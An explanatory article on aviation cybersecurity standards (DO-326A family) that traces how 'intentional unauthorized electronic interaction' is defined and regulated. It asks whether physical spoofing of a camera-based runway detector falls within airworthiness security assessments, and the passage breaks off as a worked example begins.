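# Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interaction in DO-326A and the Spoofing of Physical Sensors

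## The standards, the threat they address and the sensors in question

DO-326A is the aviation industry's standard process for protecting the safety of an aircraft from intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). Roughly, IUEI is a deliberate human act that could affect an aircraft through unauthorized access to its information or system interfaces, or by disrupting or changing them. Loading altered software into an aircraft from a maintenance laptop is a clear case.

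In a harder case, an airliner uses a camera and software to find the runway and help guide the landing. Someone places a large printed pattern in the grass beside the runway, and the software stops finding the runway, although nobody has touched the aircraft or its networks. The question is whether the pattern falls under airworthiness security, the discipline that protects an aircraft's safety from intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). If it does, the manufacturer has to assess it before the design can be approved. Otherwise, the threat will be addressed only if another requirement covers it.

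### Type certification and ordinary safety analysis

A new airliner design needs a regulator's approval before it can enter service. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The approval is called a type certificate. Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes type certification as design approval of aircraft and component parts. A company that later wants to modify the design, for example by adding a landing camera, applies for a supplemental type certificate covering the change.

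Each project has a certification basis, the set of rules its design must meet. For large airplanes, the American rules are in part 25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations and the European rules are in the parallel CS-25. "Large" means transport category, and Walsh's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards For Aircraft* gives the threshold as more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds.

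Section 25.1309, numbered the same in both books, covers system failures. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate the effect of each on the aircraft as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The customary limits on average probability per flight hour are about one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one.

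The landing camera shows how the rating depends on use. If the pilots can see the runway and land by eye, losing the software's help matters little, and the failure might rate as minor. If the airplane is landing itself in poor visibility and the software places the runway well to the left of its true position, the error can be catastrophic. Engineers would then look for redundancy. If two camera channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is well below the limit.

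That calculation does not work for deliberate attacks. Nobody knows how often someone will try to fool a camera with a printed pattern, and one pattern may fool both cameras at once because both view the same grass. Airworthiness security therefore keeps severity but replaces probability. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) defines risk as the severity of the effect combined with the feasibility or difficulty of the attack. The effect of a successful attack is called the threat condition, and the feasibility rating is called the level of threat.

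Networking gave regulators a more specific reason to want something new. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, calls the agency's existing regulations, including 25.1309, inadequate for weaknesses that come from connecting aircraft systems to each other and to the outside. It lists ten sources of such weaknesses. They include software that technicians load in the field, maintenance laptops, links at the airport gate, USB devices and satellite communications. Two others, wireless sensor networks and the digital data in satellite navigation signals, come closer to sensing. A scene in front of a camera is not on the list. The FAA offers the ten only as examples, so the omission proves little, but it fits the history. The rule-writers were responding to airplanes that had become sets of connected computers, and were not yet considering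 airplanes that use cameras to recognize things.

### The documents

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, jointly produce the DO-326A family of standards. Each document has an American number beginning with DO and a European number beginning with ED, and EASA treats the two versions as equivalent.

| Documents | Title | What it gives the applicant | Edition EASA recognizes in AMC 20-42 |
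|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A / ED-202A | Airworthiness Security Process Specification | The activities to carry out and the evidence to hand over | The same, from 2014 |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations | Ways of carrying those activities out | The same, from 2018 |
| DO-355A / ED-204A | Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness | Guidance on keeping the protection working in service | The earlier DO-355 / ED-204, from 2014 |

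For the landing camera, DO-326A would require a manufacturer that has chosen to follow the standard to work out how someone could attack the camera system and to record the result for the regulator. DO-356A would help with that analysis, including the rating of each attack. DO-355A would apply later, when an airline's technicians load new software into the system and someone has to check that it is the right software.

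EUROCAE published a revision of the process document, ED-202B, on 17 October 2024, according to *New Publication* (Goebel, 2024), a notice on EASA's community site. The American counterpart is DO-326B. The full text costs non-members 205 euros, but EUROCAE's public summary, *ED-202B* (2024), lists three main changes: a better discussion of the security process in one section, a better discussion of change impact analysis, and a new questionnaire for that analysis. In change impact analysis, a company modifying an aircraft decides whether the modification affects security and how much of the earlier assessment it must redo. Fitting a camera and a runway detector to an existing airliner is such a modification, so the revision is of some practical use here. However, the summary lists no change to what counts as IUEI, so it gives no reason to think the new edition settles the case of the printed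 pattern.

### How the standards gain legal force

An RTCA or EUROCAE standard becomes binding only when a regulator or a contract invokes it. Europe and the United States have done this in different ways.

EASA's decision of 1 July 2020 added general cybersecurity provisions to the certification specifications for large airplanes (CS 25.1319), small airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. The FAA reports that EASA directly adopted the wording of an American advisory group on which EASA had sat. That wording requires the airplane's equipment, systems and networks to be protected from IUEI that may harm the airplane's safety. The applicant shows this protection by identifying and assessing the security risks and mitigating them as necessary.

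AMC 20-42 then describes one "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), and the applicant may choose another if EASA accepts it. The core is a product information security risk assessment (PISRA), for which EASA accepts the process in ED-202A. As of August 2026, AMC 20-42 cites ED-202A and the 2014 edition of ED-204, and does not mention the newer ED-202B or ED-204A. (It also lists the American methods document as DO-356, but the date of June 2018 and a later paragraph make clear that EASA means DO-356A.) EASA offers to discuss credit for work done under older editions but makes no such offer for newer ones. A manufacturer that wants to rely on ED-202B should therefore raise it with EASA early rather than assume it will be accepted.

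The United States has addressed IUEI one airplane design at a time. When part 25 has no adequate standard for a novel or unusual design feature, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule that applies only to that design and becomes part of its certification basis. The FAA first did this for IUEI with the Boeing 787, and says it has done so since for every new transport airplane project and every relevant design change. From 2013 to 2022 it issued 68 cybersecurity special conditions, which on average took about 170 staff hours and cost the agency $13,498 each. Applicants at first met these conditions by following positions the FAA set out in project papers. After RTCA published its documents, industry asked to use them as the means of compliance, and the FAA now accepts them.

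The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the procedure in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026). The applicant writes a risk assessment for the special condition, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and decide how to address the risks. The applicant must mitigate any risk to the FAA's satisfaction before certification. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype under FAA-approved test plans.

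The FAA took almost ten years to propose a general rule. It asked an advisory committee for recommendations in December 2014, the committee's working group reported in August 2016, and Congress told the agency in 2018 to consider the recommendations. The proposed rule, published on 21 August 2024, would add section 25.1319 to part 25 and similar paragraphs for engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify and assess the security risks from all IUEI, mitigate them as necessary for safety, functionality and continued airworthiness, and write instructions for maintaining the protections. Unlike EASA, the FAA proposed nothing for small airplanes or helicopters because it considered the existing rules sufficient for them.

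This rule still appears to be a proposal. The FAA kept issuing special conditions after proposing it, for the Boeing 747-400 in FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) and for the Boeing 757-200 in FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), dated 1 June 2026. On the same day, *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the agency had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. More special conditions followed on 18 June for the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet, according to *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) from the aggregator PolicyRisk. In mid-July, GAO still used the phrase "if finalized" when writing about the rule.

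There is less evidence about the rule after July. FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list last updated on 15 September, includes no final rule with this title. But the list also omits a final rule on radio altimeters that PolicyRisk describes, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the rule has not been issued. Anyone with a current project can check its status in the Federal Register.

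A different proposal, dated 26 June 2026, is easy to confuse with this one because it would also write frequently issued special conditions into part 25. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, describes it as covering cabin interiors, emergency exits, propeller levers and thrust reversers, and does not mention cybersecurity.

An American applicant in 2026 must first meet the special condition in its own certification basis, which is worded differently from the proposed rule. The conditions for the 757-200 never use the phrase "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" (IUEI). They require protection from access by unauthorized sources outside the airplane and an assessment of "electronic system security threats", and the FAA's explanation refers to unauthorized wired or wireless electronic connections. A printed pattern makes no such connection, so someone who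 read only the clause on access would exclude it. The clause on threats is worded more loosely, and an applicant who complies by using DO-326A also adopts its definition of IUEI.

### Learned detectors, spoofing and jamming

The runway software in the example is a learned detector. In older image software, a programmer writes the rule by hand, such as looking for two long converging edges and then for white bars across the near end. For a learned detector, developers collect many pictures, mark the runway in each, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's answers match the marks. The resulting detector can work very well on pictures like those it was trained on, but nobody can tell from the numbers which features of a picture it relies on. Some of those features may mean nothing to a pilot, so an attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer with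 a pattern that a person would dismiss as odd advertising.

Cameras are only one of the sensors that can feed such a detector. An infrared camera detects heat, a lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. All of them take in signals from their surroundings and cannot authenticate the source. In physical-world sensor spoofing, the attacker exploits this by manipulating light, heat, radio energy, sound or objects around the sensor, without entering the aircraft's networks. The same attacker could instead corrupt the detector's file on its way into the aircraft, and the landing might go wrong in the same way. That attack uses field-loadable software, the first item on the FAA's list. The definition can therefore cover one attack and exclude another that has the same effect.

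A jammer emits energy so that a receiver or sensor loses the true signal. For example, radio noise can drown out a satellite navigation signal, or a laser can dazzle a camera. A spoofer presents a false signal or scene that the receiver or sensor accepts as true, so a spoofed navigation receiver reports the wrong position for the aircraft. The difference matters greatly for safety because equipment can often detect that it has lost a signal and warn the crew, while a convincing false signal may raise no warning.

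Spoofing and jamming are both current problems in radio. A second GAO report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published in September 2026, says that the FAA has identified them as threats to American airspace and international routes, and it maps places where they affect satellite navigation. It adds that an attacker could send false cancellations of flight clearances over the text links that pilots use. Yet in July GAO had written that there were no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics aboard the aircraft. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if a false signal reaching an antenna does not count as a cyberattack on the equipment behind it. GAO's wording therefore does not settle whether spoofing a sensor is a cyberattack.

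The printed pattern is a form of spoofing, though not a clear-cut one, because the aircraft loses its runway detection, as it would under jamming. The pattern emits no energy of its own, and the true image of the runway still reaches the camera undisturbed. The detector processes the altered scene as an ordinary one and produces a wrong result. The distinction matters because the definition the FAA uses explicitly excludes electromagnetic jamming but does not mention spoofing.

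## Reading the definition clause by clause

The exclusion of jamming is one phrase in a definition that has existed in several wordings since 2010. The version to start from is the one in DO-326A, which applicants adopt along with the standard. In the published scope of the standard, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), the definition of IUEI has five parts:

- a cause: "human-initiated actions with the potential to affect the aircraft";
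- seven unauthorized acts: access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification and destruction;
- an object of those acts: "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces";
- two inclusions: what malware does on the devices it infects, and the "logical effects" that external systems have on those of the aircraft;
- two exclusions: "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming".

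### The published versions

The seven acts have stayed the same since the first edition, but nearly all the wording around them has changed. That edition, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2010), defined an "information security threat" and did not use the term IUEI. The 2014 wording replaced that definition, and EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2015), the first ED-203, repeated the 2014 wording. RTCA and EUROCAE reworded the definition for DO-356A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018).

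The two bodies also share a glossary, EUROCAE's ER-013A, *Aeronautical Information System Security Glossary* (2021). In a footnote to its 2024 proposal, the FAA quotes an "RTCA Glossary", evidently the American copy of the same document. In the main text, the FAA gives a slightly different definition.

| Text | What happens | What it happens to | Named inclusions | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
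| ED-202 (2010) | Human action, "intentional or unintentional", with an adverse effect on safety | "data and/or data interfaces" | Malware, forged data, access by other systems to aircraft systems | Physical security threats |
| DO-326A / ED-202A (2014) | "human-initiated actions" | "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces" | Malware on infected devices, "logical effects" of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |
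| DO-356A / ED-203A (2018) | "a circumstance or event" due to human action | "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" | Malware, forged data, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance" |
| Glossary, as quoted in the FAA's footnote (2024) | As in DO-356A | As in DO-356A | Malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" |
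| FAA proposal, main text (2024) | As in DO-356A | As in DO-356A | Malware, effects of external systems | "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |

### Human action and intent

A person has to cause the event. Lightning, worn connectors and random memory errors therefore stay with ordinary safety analysis under section 25.1309. In the 2014 wording the threat is the action itself, and in the 2018 wording it is a circumstance or event that human action brings about. Suppose someone hides malware in a software file in March and the aircraft first runs it in June. The 2014 threat is what the person did in March, together with its effects. The 2018 threat can be the event in June on its own. Both versions name malware, so the applicant has to assess the file either way. (The 2018 sentence is also oddly built. Word for word, it has human action "resulting from" unauthorized access, when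 the access is presumably the human action.)

It is harder to tell whether the definition requires intent. The threat's name contains the word "intentional", but the 2014 definition requires only that the actions be human-initiated. The 2010 edition expressly included unintentional action, so it covered a technician who loads the wrong navigation database by mistake. The 2014 edition excludes that mistake if "intentional" in the name counts as part of the definition.

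EASA could have settled the point when it consulted on NPA 2019-01, the notice of proposed amendment that led to its current cybersecurity provisions. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) records 287 comments from 32 stakeholders. In comment 187, John Connolly of the engineering firm Atkins objected that the proposal treated IUEI as the only source of threat and ignored unintended interventions. He wanted guidance based on a two-by-two grid that classified acts as intended or unintended and as malicious or non-malicious. EASA marked the comment "noted", meaning that it thought no change to the text was required, and replied only that the definition can be found in ED-202A.

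Ordinary network security has an example for every box in Connolly's grid. A criminal who alters aircraft software acts intentionally and with malice. A passenger who probes the cabin network out of curiosity acts intentionally but without malice, and the technician with the wrong database has neither intent nor malice. The last box, unintended but malicious, fits a technician who unknowingly carries someone else's malware to the aircraft on a USB stick. IUEI covers this last case because every version of the definition includes malware, and the malware's author acted on purpose. It also appears to cover the curious passenger, because no version requires malice. But in F3532, a separate standard on IUEI, ASTM (2023) defines the actors as individuals, groups or states "with malicious intent".

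The old wording still appears in *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights* (Martini, 2024), a training presentation by a senior EASA expert that quotes the ER-013 glossary on airworthiness security. The quoted entry first refers to protection from "intentional" interaction, then explains this as harm from human action, "intentional or unintentional". Martini attributes the entry to ED-202A, but its language is much closer to the 2010 edition, including the phrase "data and/or data interfaces", so it is probably a leftover. An applicant wanting to include honest mistakes in the security assessment could cite the entry, though the safety assessment would normally cover them anyway.

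### What "unauthorized" adds

In the 2010 edition, the definition covered any human action "using" access, modification and so on, whether or not the person had permission. RTCA and EUROCAE added the word "unauthorized" in 2014, so someone must now be acting without permission.

Grammatically, "unauthorized" applies to all seven acts, so an applicant has to consider permission for each act, not once for each person. A technician may have permission to connect a laptop and load software, but not to load a file he has altered. His modification is then unauthorized even though his access is authorized, and one unauthorized act is enough to meet this part of the definition. Similarly, a passenger has permission to use the cabin Wi-Fi but not to send commands through it to the avionics.

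Martini distinguishes "unauthorized" from "unlawful". A passenger who plugs a laptop into a service socket under the seat may break no law but still lacks permission. None of the published versions identifies who gives that permission. For a maintenance port it is presumably the airline, acting on the manufacturer's instructions. The question is harder to answer for an interface that accepts any correctly formatted message from any sender, since being designed to accept a message hardly amounts to authorizing the sender.

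### The seven acts and the safety limit

The seven acts broadly correspond to the three classic aims of information security, which are keeping information confidential, correct and available. Disclosure breaks confidentiality. It seldom endangers a flight directly, but someone who steals a supplier's software-signing key can later sign an altered version of the software. Modification and destruction include changing or erasing a navigation database. Denial and disruption include flooding an onboard network with traffic until genuine messages no longer arrive in time. Access and use are broader and can cover the early steps of an attack, before anything has gone wrong.

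These categories overlap, and an applicant does not have to choose one. In Martini's example, an attacker gives the crew a malformed flight plan, which reaches a cockpit display from an electronic flight bag, the tablet or laptop on which pilots keep charts and plans. When the pilot activates the plan, the display software crashes. The attacker has misused an interface meant to receive flight plans and has denied the crew the display. The display's software is unchanged, and the pilot did nothing wrong. Martini still uses the case to illustrate a threat condition, so an attack can work entirely through the content a system receives.

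The phrase "potential to affect the aircraft" covers an attack even if nobody has carried it out. But the FAA requires protection only where an attack may adversely affect safety. Its example, taken from its advisory committee's working group report, is a device that processes passengers' credit cards. Such a device may raise security issues, but airworthiness rules don't cover them unless they can spread to systems that matter for safety.

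Connolly objected to this limit in comment 189. He argued that the European proposal addressed safety but neglected functionality, and that a cyberattack may "deceive, deny, destroy, degrade and/or disrupt" an air system in ways that harm both. EASA again marked the comment "noted". Two of his five verbs, deceive and degrade, have no direct counterpart among the seven acts, and neither was added to the definition. The FAA's later proposal mentions functionality, but only in describing how far an applicant must mitigate a risk that has already met the safety criterion.

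### Information and interfaces

The 2014 wording required both the information and the interfaces to be electronic, but the 2018 wording and the glossary dropped "electronic" in both places. The change affects, for example, how the definition applies to a forged paper work order that instructs a technician to load an old, vulnerable version of some software. Under the 2014 wording, the attack touches electronic information only when the technician loads the file, whereas under the later wording the work order itself is already "information". The glossary entry for "information security", as Martini quotes it, supports this broad reading because it covers data in any form, electronic or physical. But the name of the threat still contains "electronic", so a forgery that never affects electronics would presumably remain outside the definition.

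Dropping "electronic" has a smaller effect on interfaces. A data port is an electronic interface on any reading. A cockpit keypad has mechanical keys with electronics behind them, so there is a weak argument that the 2014 wording excludes it, but the later wording clearly covers it.

In every version since 2014, the words "aircraft system" describe the interfaces, not the information. An attacker who alters an update on a supplier's server has therefore modified information under the definition before any aircraft receives the file. EASA's summary of its 2020 decision describes the threat more narrowly, as unauthorized interaction with the aircraft's "on-board electronic networks and systems". Under that description, the attack starts when the file reaches the aircraft. The summary does not override the definition, but it suggests that EASA was thinking of attacks on systems aboard the aircraft.

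Connolly had made a similar observation in comment 183. He found that the proposed changes centered on information technology and wanted them to also address "operating technology", meaning the computers that run physical equipment, at the avionics level. EASA replied only "noted", neither accepting nor correcting his description of the proposal.

### What the inclusions change

Only some versions of the definition mention forged data. The 2010 edition included it, but DO-326A does not. The first DO-356, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (September 2014), included it again and called the threat "electronic interference". DO-356A went back to "interaction" and kept forged data, but the glossary definition that the FAA quotes omits it.

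The two words are useful because an invented message neither modifies nor destroys existing information. Suppose an attacker on the airport gate network sends the aircraft a false statement of its loaded weight under the airline's name. This is forged data under DO-356A, with nothing more to show, but under DO-326A the applicant has to argue that the attacker made unauthorized use of an interface. That argument should succeed. Leaving forged data out of a list of inclusions does not exclude it, because such a list normally gives examples without closing the category.

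The inclusion of external systems has widened over time. The 2010 edition used the phrase "access by other systems to aircraft systems", which suggests a connection. DO-326A replaced access with "logical effects", meaning effects produced through data and commands. DO-356A and the FAA's main text use "effects" without "logical". Suppose an attacker alters the controller of a ground power cart over the airport network, so that the cart supplies too high a voltage to a parked aircraft. The harm to the aircraft is electrical, not logical, so the inclusion in DO-326A does not cover it. The later wording does, unless the overvoltage counts as a physical attack.

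### Physical attacks, jamming and disturbance

None of the published wordings defines a physical attack, but two sources indicate its core meaning. The FAA explains that its term for this field, "aircraft system information security/protection", excludes people who gain physical access to the aircraft to damage its systems. It gives improper maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wire bundles as examples, and says that other federal agencies deal with them. DO-356A calls physical attacks "aviation security" and refers readers to Annex 17 of the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation.

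The sensible way to distinguish a physical attack from an electronic interaction is by how the harm comes about. Cutting a wire is physical damage, while altering a file is not. Physical presence alone cannot be the test, because the FAA lists maintenance laptops among the sources of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, even though someone who plugs one into a maintenance port is as close to the aircraft as someone who cuts a wire.

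The FAA's two definitions differ on how jamming relates to physical attacks. The main text lists "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" as two separate exclusions, so an applicant can read "physical attacks" as narrowly as the wire-cutting examples suggest. The footnote has "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", which makes jamming one kind of physical attack. Since a jammer touches nothing and can be far away, the footnote's category must include at least some attacks that use energy from a distance. An applicant cannot tell from the wording how many others it includes.

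This could matter for a wireless link at the gate. An attacker who sends the link thousands of well-formed connection requests is denying service through the content of messages, which is IUEI in both versions. Overwhelming the link with radio noise is jamming, which both versions exclude. A device that transmits deliberately broken fragments of messages, so that the receiver keeps discarding genuine traffic, falls between the two. Under the main text, the applicant only has to decide whether this is jamming. Under the footnote, even if it is not, the applicant must also decide whether it is similar enough to jamming to be a physical attack too. The FAA says that the footnote gives the definition "for purposes of this rulemaking" and that the main text gives what the term "means", so neither clearly takes precedence.

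DO-356A excludes "electromagnetic disturbance", which is a wider term than jamming. Electrical engineers normally use it for any electromagnetic effect that can degrade equipment, whether or not a radio receiver is involved. For example, a strong field next to a network cable may corrupt the messages in it. This is a disturbance, but it is doubtful whether it counts as jamming, because no radio signal has been lost. The 2018 wording therefore widened an exclusion, while also restoring forged data to the inclusions.

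### Matters outside the standard

DO-326A has another list of omissions, separate from the definition. The standard does not address:

- physical security, or physical attacks on the aircraft or on ground elements;
- the security of airports, airlines and air traffic service providers, such as access to airplanes, control facilities and data centers;
- communication, navigation and surveillance services that national agencies or their international equivalents manage.

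The examples of such services are GPS, the satellite-based and ground-based systems that supplement it (SBAS and GBAS), air traffic control communications, and ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions.

This list limits what the document covers, whereas the exclusions in the definition limit what counts as the threat. An attack on an airline's data center can therefore be IUEI even though protecting the data center is someone else's responsibility. According to the published scope of the European counterpart, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), the security activities do not directly address the policies and procedures of external systems, but the assessment has to include any dependency that aircraft systems may have on those systems. The applicant does this by writing down its assumptions. For flight plans that come from the airline's data center,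 it might record that the airline checks the source of each plan before sending it on. If the airline does not, the assessment needs revising.

That European scope text does not contain the American list of omitted services, although RTCA describes ED-202A and DO-326A as the same document. The first DO-356 repeated the list, but the scope of DO-356A drops it. On the safest reading, which combines the two texts, DO-326A does not require an aircraft manufacturer to secure GPS or ADS-B as a service, but their omission alone does not excuse it from considering how its own equipment depends on them.

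### What the advisory committee had in mind

EASA's rule and the FAA's proposal both derive from the advisory committee's working group, so the group's idea of the threat is evidence of what the phrase was meant to cover. In the Federal Register notice that set the group's task (2015), the FAA warned that unauthorized access to aircraft systems and networks could lead to malicious use of the networks. It also warned that worms and viruses could cause the loss or corruption of data such as software, databases and configuration files. The group made 30 recommendations, all by full consensus.

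The group's suggested rule uses the phrase "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" without defining it. According to the FAA, the report also discussed how threats can spread from one system to another, which is why the proposed rule has applicants consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". All of this concerns networks and the data on them, which supports a network-centered reading of IUEI but does not prove that the group considered and rejected other kinds of attack.

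### Which wording to use

The authorities refer to different documents for the definition. EASA answered comment 187 by sending the reader to ED-202A, but its guidance, AMC 20-42, also recognizes ED-203A, which defines the threat differently. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026), on EASA's community site, confirms that AMC 20-42 recognizes both documents. The American committee's work program, RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216 Aeronautical Information Systems Security* (2026), calls the glossary "currently the master" for definitions, and the FAA's footnote also relies on the glossary.

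ER-042, which EUROCAE published in July 2026 to answer industry's questions about the standards, is unlikely to resolve this. It is identical to RTCA's RR-003. According to the public description, EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), the document contains answers of no more than two pages and longer papers on particular sections of ED-203A. The description does not mention the definition, and it states that the answers "do not affect compliance".

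Minutes of a joint committee meeting in spring 2025 (RTCA, 2025) help explain the modest status of such a document. One participant noted that the FAA can directly use only consensus standards, and that a report is not one. Another suggested keeping to non-controversial items to avoid disrupting projects already under way. If the committee followed that advice, it would probably have left out a dispute about the scope of IUEI.

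The committee plans to revise the texts. It expects to approve a new glossary by March 2027 and publish it that June, and to approve DO-356B by December 2028 and publish it in March 2029. An applicant with a project before then should state in its certification plan which version of the definition it is using. If one version covers a particular attack and another doesn't, the applicant should get the authority's agreement before relying on the version that excludes it.

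## Setting the security perimeter and identifying attack paths

An applicant applies the definition of IUEI to a particular aircraft by carrying out a product information security risk assessment (PISRA). Early in the assessment, they set a security perimeter around the system and identify the attack paths into it. A camera lens can be excluded at this point, before anyone has considered how hard it would be to fool the camera or how much harm that would do.

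### The steps of the assessment

In AMC 20-42, EASA expects the applicant to:

1. determine the security environment, including what the applicant assumes about outside organizations and processes;
2. identify the assets;
3. identify the attack paths;
4. assess the effect on safety if an attack on those assets succeeds;
5. rate the level of threat, taking existing protection into account;
6. decide whether each risk, as a combination of severity and level of threat, is acceptable;
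7. mitigate any unacceptable risk and check how well the mitigation works;
8. repeat the last two steps until all the remaining risks are acceptable.

For each acceptable risk, the applicant writes a justification that includes the means of keeping the risk acceptable once the aircraft is in service.

The security perimeter separates the system from its security environment. An attack could come from anything outside the perimeter, so the applicant's assumptions about the environment affect every later rating. For example, an applicant might assume that only the airline's technicians can open the avionics bay. If cleaners and caterers can open it too, an attack through a socket in the bay is easier than the assessment indicates.

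An aircraft has more than one security perimeter. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024) describes two preliminary risk assessments in ED-202A, one at the aircraft level and one at the system level. Other equipment on the same aircraft is inside the aircraft's perimeter but outside the perimeter of the system under assessment. An attacker may reach the system through that equipment.

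EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2023), which concerns the information security of aviation organizations, uses ED-202's definition of an attack path: "The path, interface, and actions by which an attacker executes an attack". By this definition, an attack path needs an interface as well as a route.

Publicly available sources differ on how severe an effect must be before it needs a full assessment. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (Lomas, 2025), an article from a company that sells security tests, puts the threshold at a major effect. ASTM's standard for small airplanes requires a full assessment only for hazardous and catastrophic effects. EASA sets no single threshold in AMC 20-42. It says a major effect may be unacceptable on a large airplane, depending on the threat level and the scenario, while the same risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

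### Interfaces as data flows

ASTM F3532, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2022), contains a detailed open method for listing interfaces. ASTM offers it as an alternative to the DO-326A family, and it uses almost the same definition of IUEI as DO-356A. The next edition (ASTM, 2023) kept the clauses on interfaces, and the current edition is ASTM (2025).

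ASTM describes each data flow in two ways. The physical flow is how information travels, meaning the particular cable, bus or radio link and its direction. The logical flow is what information travels, including the programs that send and receive it and the protocol they use. When a technician connects a laptop to an avionics unit, there may be one physical flow over an Ethernet cable and two logical flows, one carrying fault reports out of the unit and the other carrying new software into it.

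The applicant needs both descriptions because a modification may change only one of them. Replacing the cable with Wi-Fi doesn't change the fault reports or software, but it may let someone outside the avionics bay reach the unit. Adding a remote-control program to the laptop gives an attacker new commands to misuse, even though the cable is unchanged.

Before drawing up these flows, the applicant checks whether the design connects to any external network or device. If it does not, the applicant need only state that the security requirements do not apply. ASTM's sample statement is that all information flows outward across the perimeter and nothing is transmitted to the airplane's systems. If information flows inward, the applicant must address IUEI.

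ASTM gives four examples of connections that need assessment, and adds that there may be others:

- wireless links such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth;
- sockets and card slots that people can reach without special tools;
- new ways of loading software or databases;
- new services over an existing link.

It exempts functions that use services from trusted providers, such as satellite navigation and ADS-B, on the grounds that other rules already cover how those services work with aircraft.

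### Rating the level of threat

Lomas describes three factors used to rate an attack path. The first is preparation, which is easy if public information is enough and hard if the attacker needs an insider's knowledge. The second is the window of opportunity, which ranges from any time to particular flight modes only. The third is the means of execution, which covers the attacker's skill and whether the attack requires more than standard tools. The protection against the attack then receives a score from 0 (none) to 30 (very high), where a high score means a low level of threat.

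Suppose a cabin Wi-Fi router still uses the default password printed in its public manual. Any passenger can prepare the attack by reading the manual, try it at any time during the flight and carry it out with a phone, so the protection score should be close to zero. A debug connector inside a locked bay is much harder to attack if it needs special equipment and unpublished documents. An attacker who controls the router may be able to move to a maintenance server and from there to the avionics, and Lomas notes that the assessment has to calculate every possible move of this kind.

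ASTM uses three levels of protection. It normally requires "High" protection against a hazardous threat condition and "Very High" against a catastrophic one, though authorities may accept less for some classes of small airplane. For the least demanding class, "Moderate" protection can be enough even against a catastrophic effect.

"Very High" protection requires several layers, so that a single attack or technique cannot defeat them all. The applicant checks the layers for three properties:

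- independence, meaning that each layer works without input from the others;
- diversity, meaning that the layers do not share a design weakness;
- isolation, meaning that an attacker who has broken one layer cannot use it to reach the next.

Two password checks that rely on the same faulty program fail the test of diversity, even if the passwords are different.

### Security assurance levels and testing

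Even a well-chosen security measure can be badly built, so the security assurance level (SAL) classifies how much confidence the applicant needs in the protection, from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest). According to Blecken and colleagues, the applicant sets the SAL during the security risk analysis, and the SAL determines how many of the assurance objectives in ED-203A the applicant must meet. Some of these objectives are specific to security, and others concern how engineers develop the system.

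The SAL is easy to confuse with the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop software or hardware based on what happens if it fails. The two levels can differ widely for the same component. If a filter between the passenger network and the avionics stops passing traffic, for example, passengers lose only their moving map, so the filter might have the lowest level, DAL E. But an attacker who gets through it would expose the avionics, so the same filter may need a high SAL. RTCA's *December 2023 Plenary WG72 SC216 Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that the FAA requires a security designation so that it looks at systems of this kind. The committee planned to cover the relation between SAL and DAL in its answers to industry, and saw a need to clarify several parts of DO-356A.

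When the assessment leads to mitigation, testing has to show that the mitigation works. EASA expects a combination of analysis, inspections, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing, with tests from an adversary's point of view "when necessary". ASTM requires tests with normal inputs, with invalid and out-of-range inputs, and with system failures that might undermine the protection.

Lomas describes a more aggressive stage called refutation, in which testers presume the system is insecure until they have evidence otherwise. They look for flaws nobody has reported yet, partly by fuzzing, or sending large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether the software misbehaves. He recommends giving the testers the source code and access to the design team, because an outsider who finds nothing in two weeks may not have had enough time.

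### An illustration: the runway detector

The following example is invented, and its ratings are only plausible judgments. A camera in an airliner's nose sends images to a detector unit, a computer that uses a learned detector to find the runway. The unit reports the runway's position to the autopilot, which lands the airplane in poor visibility. A wrong position could be catastrophic. If the unit reports no runway, the crew gets a warning and abandons the landing, an outcome the applicant rates as major.

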